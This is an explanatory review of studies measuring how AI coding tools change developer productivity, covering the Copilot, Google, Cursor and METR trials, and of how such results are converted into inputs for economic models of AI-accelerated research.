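# Measured effects of AI tools on software and machine-learning engineers, and their use in models of AI research

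## What productivity studies measure and what research models need

AI coding tools use large language models to write, edit and test software on request. Early assistants mostly suggested how to finish the line a programmer was typing. By 2026, coding agents could carry out some projects of days or weeks on their own. Since 2022, economists, AI companies and independent research groups have tried to measure how much these tools speed up their users. Their results range from a modest slowdown to a self-reported fourfold gain.

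AI companies use the same tools to build AI. If better AI speeds up AI research, each advance could make the next one come sooner, and several groups of economists have built models to work out whether this would happen. Those models need an estimate of how much AI adds to research, and the productivity studies seem like the obvious source.

Results from productivity trials fit poorly into models of AI research, because the trials measure minutes per task and the models need a quantity of labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute (the computing power used to test research ideas) into one quantity, research effort. Its model needs an estimate of how much research effort grows when AI becomes slightly more capable, across everything researchers do and on top of the AI they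 already use. The paper has almost no evidence for this estimate, because a typical productivity study compares AI with no AI at a single date and for a single kind of work. In a published note, METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI and employs two of the paper's authors, called the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain one in the model.

A modeler can still convert a productivity study's result into the number a research model needs, but only in several steps, each of which requires an assumption that the study did not test.

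### Where the numbers come from

Randomized trials use chance to assign who may use AI, or on which tasks. In the simplest version, everyone gets the same made-up assignment. This makes the results easy to compare, but a short, self-contained exercise with an automatic test at the end has little in common with most paid programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) used real work instead. Developers first listed tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one.

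The alternative is to randomize by person, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR (2026) compared the two designs in a February update on its trials. Randomizing by person reduces participants' temptation to hold back tasks that would be miserable without AI. But people who dislike the idea of a month without AI are less likely to sign up, and the design needs a larger sample to detect the same effect.

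Field experiments take place in ordinary work, and some are also randomized trials. A company might give a tool to half its programmers and then count lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a shared project). Becker and colleagues object that these counts can rise with no gain in productivity, since AI may write longer code for the same function and a programmer may split one change into two.

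Surveys ask people how much longer their work would have taken without AI, or how much less they would have got done. This is hard to judge. Developers in the 2025 trial worked more slowly with AI but afterwards believed it had sped them up. Activity logs avoid the problem because they record what people did. For example, METR reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote roughly 4% of GitHub commits in early 2026. But logs have no control group, so a rise over time can't be separated into the effect of AI and the effects of other changes in the same period.

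### Reading a speedup

Conventions for reporting speedup differ, and a reader who assumes the wrong one can mistake a slowdown for a speedup. Becker and colleagues divided the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it and subtracted one, so their figure of plus 19% means that tasks took 19% more time. METR later reported a "speedup of -18%" for one group of developers, which means that their tasks took 18% less time. Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote that this use of "speedup" is a mild abuse of language, since the word properly refers to a rate and they were measuring a change in time.

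The speedup factor avoids the confusion. It is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI.

- 19% more time is a factor of 1 / 1.19 = 0.84.
- 18% less time is a factor of 1 / 0.82 = 1.22.

Percentages of time saved also understate differences at the high end. Saving 80% of the time makes work 5 times as fast, and saving 90% makes it 10 times as fast. The ends of a confidence interval convert in the same way, with the lower bound on time taken becoming the upper bound on speedup.

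Whether AI appears to speed up or slow down work can depend on which ratio is averaged. Suppose AI halves the time for one task and doubles it for another of the same length. The average ratio of time with AI to time without is (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25, which looks like a slowdown, but the average of the inverse ratio, the speedup factor, is also 1.25, which looks like a gain. Becker and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the effect on the logarithm of time, where the halving and the doubling cancel out.

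### Production functions

A production function is a formula that gives output from inputs. For AI research the inputs might be labor (L) and experiment compute (K), and the output research effort (R). The Cobb-Douglas form raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

R = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

The powers are weights that add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. Each power is an elasticity, the percentage change in output from a 1% change in that input. If labor has a weight of one half, 1% more labor gives about 0.5% more research effort, and twice the labor gives 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to its elasticity, so in principle the weights can be calculated from company accounts.

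Cobb-Douglas builds in a particular answer to how easily labor can stand in for compute. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES, leaves the answer open:

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The formula raises each input to a power, takes the weighted average, and then undoes the power. The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, compares inputs with σ near zero to left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, and inputs with a large σ to butter and margarine, which can easily replace each other.

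How much σ matters depends on how far labor grows. Here is what happens to research effort when labor rises and compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | no ceiling |

The choice of σ makes little difference if labor doubles, but a large difference if labor increases tenfold. When σ is below 1, there is a limit on output that adding labor cannot raise.

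The one serious attempt to estimate σ for AI research produced two incompatible results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how far four AI companies shifted from people to compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, reasoning that larger models need larger tests. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which the theory does not allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which neither input can replace the other. The sample was 27 company-years. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, which in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant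 and could badly distort the second estimate.

The same two formulas apply to a single researcher whose inputs are coding and everything else. The elasticity of substitution between those two inputs may differ from the one between labor and compute.

### Faster researchers and more researchers

A model that takes labor as an input needs a definition of what counts as more labor. Kwa distinguishes serial researcher uplift, where AI is as useful as making every researcher X times faster at everything, from parallel researcher uplift, where AI is as useful as having X times as many researchers working at normal speed.

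Redwood Research's essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) restates these definitions as a choice between AI and a faster or larger staff. A company's serial uplift is the X at which it would be indifferent between keeping AI and giving it up to have its whole staff work X times faster at everything, including meetings. For parallel uplift, the company would instead get X times as many staff, with a similar spread of skills and similar knowledge of the company. According to the essay, a given X is worth much less in the parallel case.

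Ten researchers generally make less progress than one researcher working ten times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find, install and test each improvement before the next round can begin. In AI research, two teams may duplicate work by discovering the same algorithm. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once without shortening any of them. People also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine them. One very fast researcher would avoid the duplication and most of the coordination, though the experiments would still take time.

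Modelers usually represent diminishing returns to added staff with an exponent on headcount. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for a company growing from 800 to 4,000 employees, so five times the staff produces about 3.1 times the output. From 4,000 to 200,000 employees they use 0.3, so fifty times the staff produces only about 3.2 times the output. They assume these exponents for the sake of argument and deliberately make them quite pessimistic. Trammell doubts the approach because, with any fixed exponent, a large enough staff could make progress arbitrarily fast. He would rather model a ceiling that rises as coordination tools improve.

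It is also unclear whether a discount based on human teams should apply to AI. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share logs without years of onboarding, which ought to help, but they also tend to have the same blind spots.

Published models count different things, so a figure of 3 has a different meaning in each and must be converted differently. Whitfill and Wu add AI copies to human researchers one for one, then apply a penalty for parallel work to labor and compute together. Redwood Research's formula uses serial speed as an input.

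### From task time to the rate of progress

The conversion runs from task time to coding uplift, then to researcher output, research labor and finally the rate of progress.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a person produces per hour of coding. Estimating it from a trial requires assuming that the trial's tasks resemble the rest of the person's coding and that the finished code is about as good with AI as without it. The recorded times must also be accurate, but some developers told METR that they could not easily say how long a task had taken with an agent, because they worked on something else while it ran.

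The effect of faster coding on a researcher's output depends on how much of the job is coding, whether AI helps with the rest, and what people do with the time they save. In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Value uplift is the factor by which AI raises the value of everything a person produces in a fixed time. It lies between the other two, because uplift on old tasks omits the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, while uplift on new tasks includes all the time saved on work that nobody would have done by hand. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this ranking for people who divide their time optimally and for whom doubling every kind of output doubles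 its value. The ranking may not hold for people who misjudge where AI helps them.

Modelers can convert researcher output into research labor if they assume that a 1.4-fold rise in a person's output is equivalent to that person working 1.4 times faster at everything, which is a serial uplift. They must also assume that the people in the study resemble those who do AI research, and that what the participants count as valuable advances the research. If a model already has a separate entry for AI systems that do research, as Cunningham and colleagues' model does, it could count agents' work twice, once as AI labor and again as the higher output of the humans who supervise them.

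The last step requires a production function, a weight for labor and an assumption about compute, usually that it stays fixed. The result applies to the speed of research at a given moment, before ideas become harder to find. It also covers only the AI progress that comes from research. The rest comes from larger training runs, and making researchers faster does not increase the size of those runs.

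Some studies measure a later step in this chain. Activity records measure code per person per day, which is code per hour multiplied by hours spent coding, so a rise might mean faster coding or more time spent coding. Survey questions about the value of one's work address researcher output directly, but the answers have all the problems of self-report.

In an example from METR's May note, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. Coding, which was half the job, is now 2 times faster, but the same day's work takes six hours, so the overall speedup is 8 / 6 = 1.33. If the engineer still works eight hours and keeps the one-to-one mix, output rises by the same factor, to five and a third of each.

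Pull requests now take less time, however, so it makes sense to write more of them relative to documents. Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, which is a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. The best plan is still to split the day evenly between the two, which produces four documents and eight pull requests. Value rises from √16 to √32, a factor of 1.41. That day's work would have taken twelve hours by hand, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 / 8 = 1.5.

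If the engineer is typical of a research staff, labor has a weight of one half in research, and compute is fixed, the rate of progress is multiplied by 1.41^0.5, or about 1.19. With the old mix of tasks, the multiplier would be about 1.15.

Doubling coding speed therefore raises the rate of research progress by less than a fifth, because the two weights multiply and 2^(0.5 × 0.5) is about 1.19. On the same assumptions, doubling the rate of progress would require coding to be 16 times faster. If the engineer cannot change the mix of tasks, even instant coding would not be enough, because the documents would still take four hours. Output could at most double, and progress could reach at most 1.41 times its old rate, unless AI also sped up the other half of the job.

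## Company trials of coding assistants

The best-known claims of large gains from AI coding tools come from trials that began in 2022, when the tools mostly offered autocomplete. Companies that made the tools or were deciding whether to adopt them ran these trials. People usually quote the results as 56%, 26% and 21%, but these figures don't all measure the same thing.

### Two timed tasks

The 56% comes from a trial of GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, the researchers recruited 95 freelancers through the hiring site Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Three of the four authors worked at GitHub, which makes Copilot, or at GitHub's owner, Microsoft.

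All the freelancers were assigned to write the same toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to read the text of a page request and return the right response, but it didn't have to handle real network traffic. The job was done when the program passed twelve automatic tests. Freelancers earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

The 35 people who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, or a speedup factor of 2.26, though Peng and colleagues describe it as 55.8% faster. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or factors of 1.27 to 9.1. This is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but very little evidence of how much. The averages exclude the roughly one quarter of participants who dropped out or did not finish.

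Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. Each extra year of experience cut the time saved by about 8 minutes, though this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The freelancers guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, which was an underestimate, whereas developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the benefit of AI tools. Nobody checked the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests.

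In the summer of 2024, Google ran a trial with a harder task, described in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). The company asked 96 of its engineers to add a message-logging service to ten files of existing code that they had not seen before. All of them received brief training in three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edits code from written instructions. A randomly chosen half then used the features, and the other half switched them off.

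Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and earlier use of AI tools, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, a speedup factor of 1.27. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, or factors of 1.67 down to 0.97, so it narrowly includes no effect. The comparison without these adjustments was statistically significant.

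AI appeared to reduce the time taken by about 35% for engineers who coded at least five hours a day and 13% for the others, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference. More senior engineers also seemed to gain more, though this result was even less certain.

Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is smaller than the Copilot one mainly because Google engineers differ from Upwork freelancers. The assignments differ just as much, since the Copilot participants wrote a simple web server from scratch, as many programmers have before, while the Google participants first had to find their way around unfamiliar code. The true difference may also be smaller than the estimates suggest, because their confidence intervals overlap.

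### Field experiments at three companies

The 26% figure comes from trials of Copilot during ordinary work. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each ran a trial with their own developers in 2022 and 2023. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the data on 4,867 people. Accenture randomized by person, while Microsoft randomized some developers individually and others by team. The manufacturer gave everybody access but randomized the start date, so some teams had Copilot six weeks before others. The outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

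Across the three companies, developers who used Copilot completed an estimated 26% more pull requests. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off many of the participants. The estimate from that experiment was a 39% fall, with a very large margin of error, and including it would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

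The estimated 26% increase in pull requests applies only to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Two weeks after Microsoft's first email, 8.5% of the developers it had invited were using the tool, and at all three companies around 30% to 40% never tried it. At Microsoft and Accenture, the offer alone raised pull requests by about 5%, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. Cui and colleagues attributed the whole increase to the developers who used Copilot, which gives an increase of about 20% for those developers. Adding the third company and giving more weight to the weeks when uptake differed most between the groups raises the estimate to 26%.

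For an AI company where nearly everyone uses the tools, the estimated effect of using them is more relevant than the estimated effect of being offered them. The estimate for users could still be too high if the people who responded to the emails had the most to gain.

Newer Microsoft employees increased their pull requests by 39%, and longer-serving employees by 13%. Junior staff increased theirs by 40%, and senior staff by 7%. Chance could explain either gap, so the evidence that AI helps novices most, which comes from two Copilot studies, is only suggestive. Google's data, if anything, suggest the opposite.

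The field experiments also provide some evidence on quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviews that approved the pull request was about 10% higher for Copilot users. The number of comments and the time taken to merge a change did not clearly differ, so there is no sign that faster coding burdened reviewers, but the estimates are too noisy to rule it out. At Accenture, the rate at which code compiled successfully fell by 17%.

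### What a count of pull requests leaves out

Taking 21% less time on a task, as in Google's trial, means working 1.27 times as fast, which is close to the factor of 1.26 for 26% more pull requests. Paradis and colleagues see the two results as broadly in line, but Google's figure is for time on a single coding task, while the pull request figure is for output over a whole week, most of which may not be spent coding.

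Suppose coding takes half of the time behind each pull request, and planning, meetings and review take the rest. If AI speeds up only the coding, it has to make coding 1.7 times faster for developers to complete 26% more pull requests in the same working week. If developers instead spent 26% more hours coding, the number of pull requests could rise by as much without any speedup. If a developer saves an hour and spends it on a better design, the count doesn't increase.

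The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their value, since correcting a spelling mistake and adding a major feature can each count as one. At Microsoft, developers completed none in 63% of the weekly records, while the highest record was 892 in a week (the researchers capped such extremes). Before the experiments, developers averaged 0.86 a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, where they change clients' live systems and every change goes through several reviews. This difference does not show that Microsoft's developers were more than six times as productive.

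Cui and colleagues avoid that comparison by measuring percentage changes within each company. This works as long as the typical pull request keeps the same size and importance. AI probably makes small, routine changes easier first, in which case the extra pull requests are worth less than the old ones.

### Later studies of coding agents

Coding agents can write a whole pull request rather than just the next line. Most studies of agents compare adopters with non-adopters, without random assignment.

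Suproteem Sarkar (2025), an economist at the University of Chicago, studied Cursor, a code editor that introduced an agent in November 2024. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organizations that had Cursor with 8 that did not, before and after the agent became the default way to generate code. Weekly merges (accepted pull requests) rose by 39% relative to the comparison group. The share of changes that teams later reversed did not rise significantly over the next six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) also reports that bug fixes fell as a share of the work.

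The comparison group was small, with only eight organizations, and the 24 organizations using Cursor had chosen to do so. An organization's total merges also rise when it hires. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, welcomed the findings but wrote that there is not yet a single definitive metric for AI's economic effect on software engineering.

Sarkar found that developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often for every 6.6 additional years of work experience, the reverse of the pattern for autocomplete. More experienced developers were also more likely to ask for a plan before any code. People who know a system well may give better instructions, but accepting more code does not necessarily mean saving more time.

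If the 24 organizations were already benefiting from Cursor, the 39% is an additional gain. That would make it unusually useful for models of AI research, which require an estimate of how better AI affects people who already use AI. But *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of code repositories, found that agents brought large gains in activity only where they were a project's first visible AI tool. Projects that already used an AI code editor gained little, or gained only briefly.

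The largest study of agents follows code all the way to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters today use AI privately. These are the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

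| What the study counted | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Measured by pull requests, the gain in output was 150%, five times the gain measured by releases. Releases are an imperfect measure too, since one may contain far more than another. The study also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

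Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for extra reviewing.

People often adopt a new tool just as they start a burst of work, which would inflate all of these figures. The researchers matched on earlier activity to correct for this, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Some bias may remain, since they estimate that autocomplete alone raised commits by 36%, which is above the interval implied by the randomized data from Cui and colleagues, whose upper end is about 33%.

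Early gains may also fade. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) tracked open-source projects after they adopted Cursor and found a temporary rise in the pace of development. Code complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers also rose, but stayed high and helped slow the projects later. An experiment with about 150 developers, which software engineering professor Miroslaw Staron describes in *AI improves productivity in the short term, without decreasing maintainability*, found no such harm, though a single assignment may be too short for the damage to accumulate.

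Review and testing are under strain in at least some places. An O'Reilly article cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams. Overall activity on its service rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version that goes to users, fell by 7%. The build success rate dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. The data have no control group, so AI may not be the only cause.

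### From a timed task to a researcher's output

A trial with a single assignment measures an assistant's effect on only one task, and the effect varies widely between tasks. An assistant might be excellent at writing web servers and useless for fixing an obscure bug. The assignment also ends when the tests pass, whereas at work engineers must then review the code and maintain it for years.

Most engineers do a lot besides coding. In the Google trial, 64% of participants reported coding for at most four hours a day, while the Upwork freelancers reported nine.

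The Google result is the most natural one to convert into researcher output, because its participants most resemble the staff of an AI company. Assume that the speedup on the logging task holds for all of a researcher's coding, that AI does nothing for the rest of the job, and that coding takes either a quarter or half of the time. Researchers might keep the same mix of tasks as before, or they might shift toward coding as it gets cheaper, as in the Cobb-Douglas example of the engineer writing documents and pull requests. Researcher output is then multiplied by:

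| Coding speedup | Coding is 25% of the job, same mix | 25%, mix shifts | 50%, same mix | 50%, mix shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (low end of interval) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1.27 (best estimate) | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| 1.67 (high end of interval) | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.29 |

A trial result of "21% faster" therefore implies anything from a 2% loss to a 29% gain in a researcher's output. Most of this range comes from the trial's margin of error, and much of the rest from uncertainty about how much of the job is coding. Whether people change their mix of tasks hardly matters for speedups this small.

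Whether the mix of work changes matters a great deal for large speedups. Under the same assumptions, the interval from Peng and colleagues implies that output would rise by a factor of 1.06 to 3.0. The top of that range assumes that coding takes half the job and becomes 9.1 times faster. If the mix stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of only 1.8 in that case. The low elasticity in Demirer and colleagues' data suggests that the true factor would be nearer to 1.8 than to 3.0, if research has similar bottlenecks.

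If labor has a weight of one half and compute is held fixed, the Google range narrows to between 0.99 and 1.14 times the original rate of research progress. These figures cover the autocomplete and editing features of mid-2024 and exclude any help with reading papers, planning experiments or interpreting results.

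## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI

METR's 2025 trial timed experienced programmers on real work. This avoided the problems of the Copilot and Google trials, which found gains but relied on made-up assignments or counts of pull requests. The programmers in METR's trial took 19% longer with AI, although they finished the trial believing it had made them faster.

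### Real tasks in familiar code

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their own project for five years and made about 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

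Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other jobs they wanted to do anyway, splitting up the longer ones where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before METR randomly chose whether to allow AI for it. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each.

On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were at or near the frontier in February and March 2025, when most of the work took place. METR gave them Cursor subscriptions and a short live training session.

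Developers reported the time they actively spent on each task, including any changes they made after another contributor reviewed the code. Time spent fixing careless AI code after review therefore counted against AI, but the reviewer's own time was not included. Because these projects have strict standards, the finished code was probably of similar quality with and without AI, which makes the times easier to compare than in most studies.

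Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. All the predictions were wrong in the same direction:

| | Time with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
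| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

METR reports a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time with AI, equivalent to speedup factors of 0.98 to 0.72. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

### How the forecasts enter the estimate

The simplest estimate divides the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it. This gives a slowdown of 34%, which is probably too large because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Adjusting for this 9% difference reduces the estimated slowdown to a little over 20%.

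Becker and colleagues make the adjustment task by task, with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε covers everything else that affects the time. The regression finds the values of α, β and δ that best fit the 246 tasks. β is the difference in log time between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks with the same forecast where it wasn't, and e^β is the ratio of their times.

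The estimate of β is about 0.174, and e^0.174 = 1.19. The standard error of β is about 0.08, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.33. Exponentiating the ends gives 1.02 and 1.39, which correspond to the 2% and 39% in METR's interval.

Random assignment alone would make the comparison unbiased, but the forecasts make it less noisy. They predicted actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. The developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced them.

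The slowdown persisted under several changes to the method. On the same tasks, it was 25% when measured by the length of the screen recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. The researchers also had to fill in the time spent after review for tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study. When they added a full hour to these tasks in one group and nothing in the other, the estimate moved only to 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour.

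The trial measures the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In about 16% of the recordings of AI-allowed tasks that METR checked, the developer never prompted a model. If permission alone did not change how long those tasks took, the slowdown on tasks where developers used AI would be about 23%.

### Why AI slowed them down

The developers did not have to use AI, and any who wanted to work quickly and noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. In principle, then, the tools should not have slowed them down. An explanation of the slowdown therefore has to cover both why work took longer with AI and why the developers kept using it.

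The most obvious reason the developers kept using AI is that they thought it was helping. They may also have accepted working more slowly because the work felt easier. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, which suggests that they found it useful in some way. But they disagreed about whether AI reduced the effort, so Becker and colleagues consider the second explanation unproven.

The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found some evidence for five, unclear or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six. One of the five is misplaced optimism, and the other four concern how well the tools fit the projects.

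One factor was how well the developers knew the work. They slowed down more on the kinds of task they rated themselves as experienced in, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. AI was more useful for unfamiliar work. One developer, who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes), thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

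The size and complexity of the projects also seemed to matter. Developers said the AI made strange edits in unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove. Much of what they knew about a project was not written down, such as which odd-looking line kept an old version working. The model had no access to this knowledge, and it was hard to put into a prompt.

Finally, the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away and starting again.

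High quality standards made this worse, since a change that works may still lack the tests, documentation and style that a project demands. In preliminary tests by METR, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to several of these projects on their own, but they typically did not meet these other requirements, which a prototype might not have. The trial did not estimate how much of the slowdown came from quality standards alone.

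Labelers classified what developers were doing in the screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, reviewing output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

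Those two activities alone do not explain why AI did not save time. Removing them would cut the time on AI-allowed tasks by 13%, but the tasks would still have taken slightly longer than without AI (1.19 × 0.87 = 1.04). Prompting and idling must have used up whatever time the developers saved on coding. This estimate is rough because the labelers started with the shorter recordings.

There is fairly good evidence against some other explanations for the slowdown. The unfamiliarity of Cursor's editor probably did not cause it, because developers who used nearly identical editors whether or not AI was allowed still slowed down by 24%. Abandoned tasks probably did not cause it either, since developers who finished every task slowed down by 21%. METR found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was prohibited, which is too little to matter much.

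AI may have led developers to do more on each task, but this is less certain. They wrote more code per task with AI, though the difference may be due to chance, and some said they added things they would otherwise have skipped. But these developers slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

All of these comparisons split an already small sample into smaller groups, and Becker and colleagues call them speculative. The trial provides much better evidence that AI slowed these developers down than it does for any explanation of the slowdown.

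### One developer's experience

The maintainer of jsdom, one of the 16 developers, later wrote a long account of taking part. jsdom imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript, and programmers mostly use it for automated testing. The maintainer, who had looked after the project since 2012, worked on 19 tasks over about a month of weekends. AI was allowed on 9 of the tasks.

Some of these were work that one might expect AI to do well. The maintainer asked Cursor's agent to write many similar tests, in folders already full of examples. The agent kept failing to follow simple conventions, such as putting a link to the relevant bug report at the top. After the maintainer had rewritten the prompt many times, the agent would produce three or four acceptable tests in a row and then go badly wrong, so the maintainer had to start a new session.

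The models were also surprisingly poor at turning web standards into code. The standards describe step by step what a browser must do, so this should be close to translation, but the models seemed to rely on older versions of the standards from their training data. In one case Gemini kept adding a numerical constant that was not in the standard, even after the maintainer pointed this out.

The maintainer expected writing tests with AI to take an hour, but it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. A performance problem forecast to take half an hour took more than four hours. These overruns made the maintainer wonder whether METR had been unlucky with the coin flips. But both groups included forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too low, such as a bug fix without AI that took 6 minutes instead of 20, so the maintainer decided to trust the average.

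Looking back, the maintainer could easily see how AI might slow the work down while seeming to speed it up. Getting the agent to do a repetitive job with as little help as possible was like a game, and more fun than typing similar code. Without AI, the maintainer just wrote code they already knew how to write. The screen recording also discouraged distractions.

The maintainer thought larger gains were most likely to come from writing detailed instructions for several agents and reviewing one agent's work while the others ran. The trial could not measure this, because its participants mostly used AI as an assistant on one task at a time.

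### Objections to the result

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the 246 tasks only partly make up for it. We can estimate fairly well from the tasks how AI affected these developers, but less well how it would affect another sixteen. Becker and colleagues tried a method that accounts for this by repeatedly drawing new samples of developers, and then of tasks within developers, and got a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at 2%, so a little more width would be enough to include no effect.

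The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) pointed out in *Are developers finally out of a job* that developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they left the AI tasks until they were tired, those tasks would take longer for reasons unrelated to AI. Experience on one task could also affect the next. Recht also objected that the regression assumes the same proportional effect for everybody, and he doubted that the trial could support a precise estimate at all.

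The point about order is valid. No developer reported scheduling tasks in this way, but METR did not observe their whole working week and cannot rule it out. Assuming a common effect seems a less serious problem, because with random assignment the regression still estimates an average effect when the effect differs between developers. Recht would have preferred a plain summary of the times in each group, but that comparison shows a larger slowdown, the 34% mentioned above.

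Recht also asked METR to publish the data so that others could run their own checks. METR has done so, and Reinhart (2025) used the data in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, an exercise for statistics students at Carnegie Mellon University.

Paying developers by the hour may also have had some effect. It gave them no financial reason to hurry, and if an agent took two minutes to respond, they might look at social media while they waited. Becker and colleagues decided against paying per task because developers might then have split up their tasks or lowered their standards. The hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so hourly pay could explain the slowdown only if AI gave developers more opportunities to waste time. The recordings show somewhat more idle time with AI.

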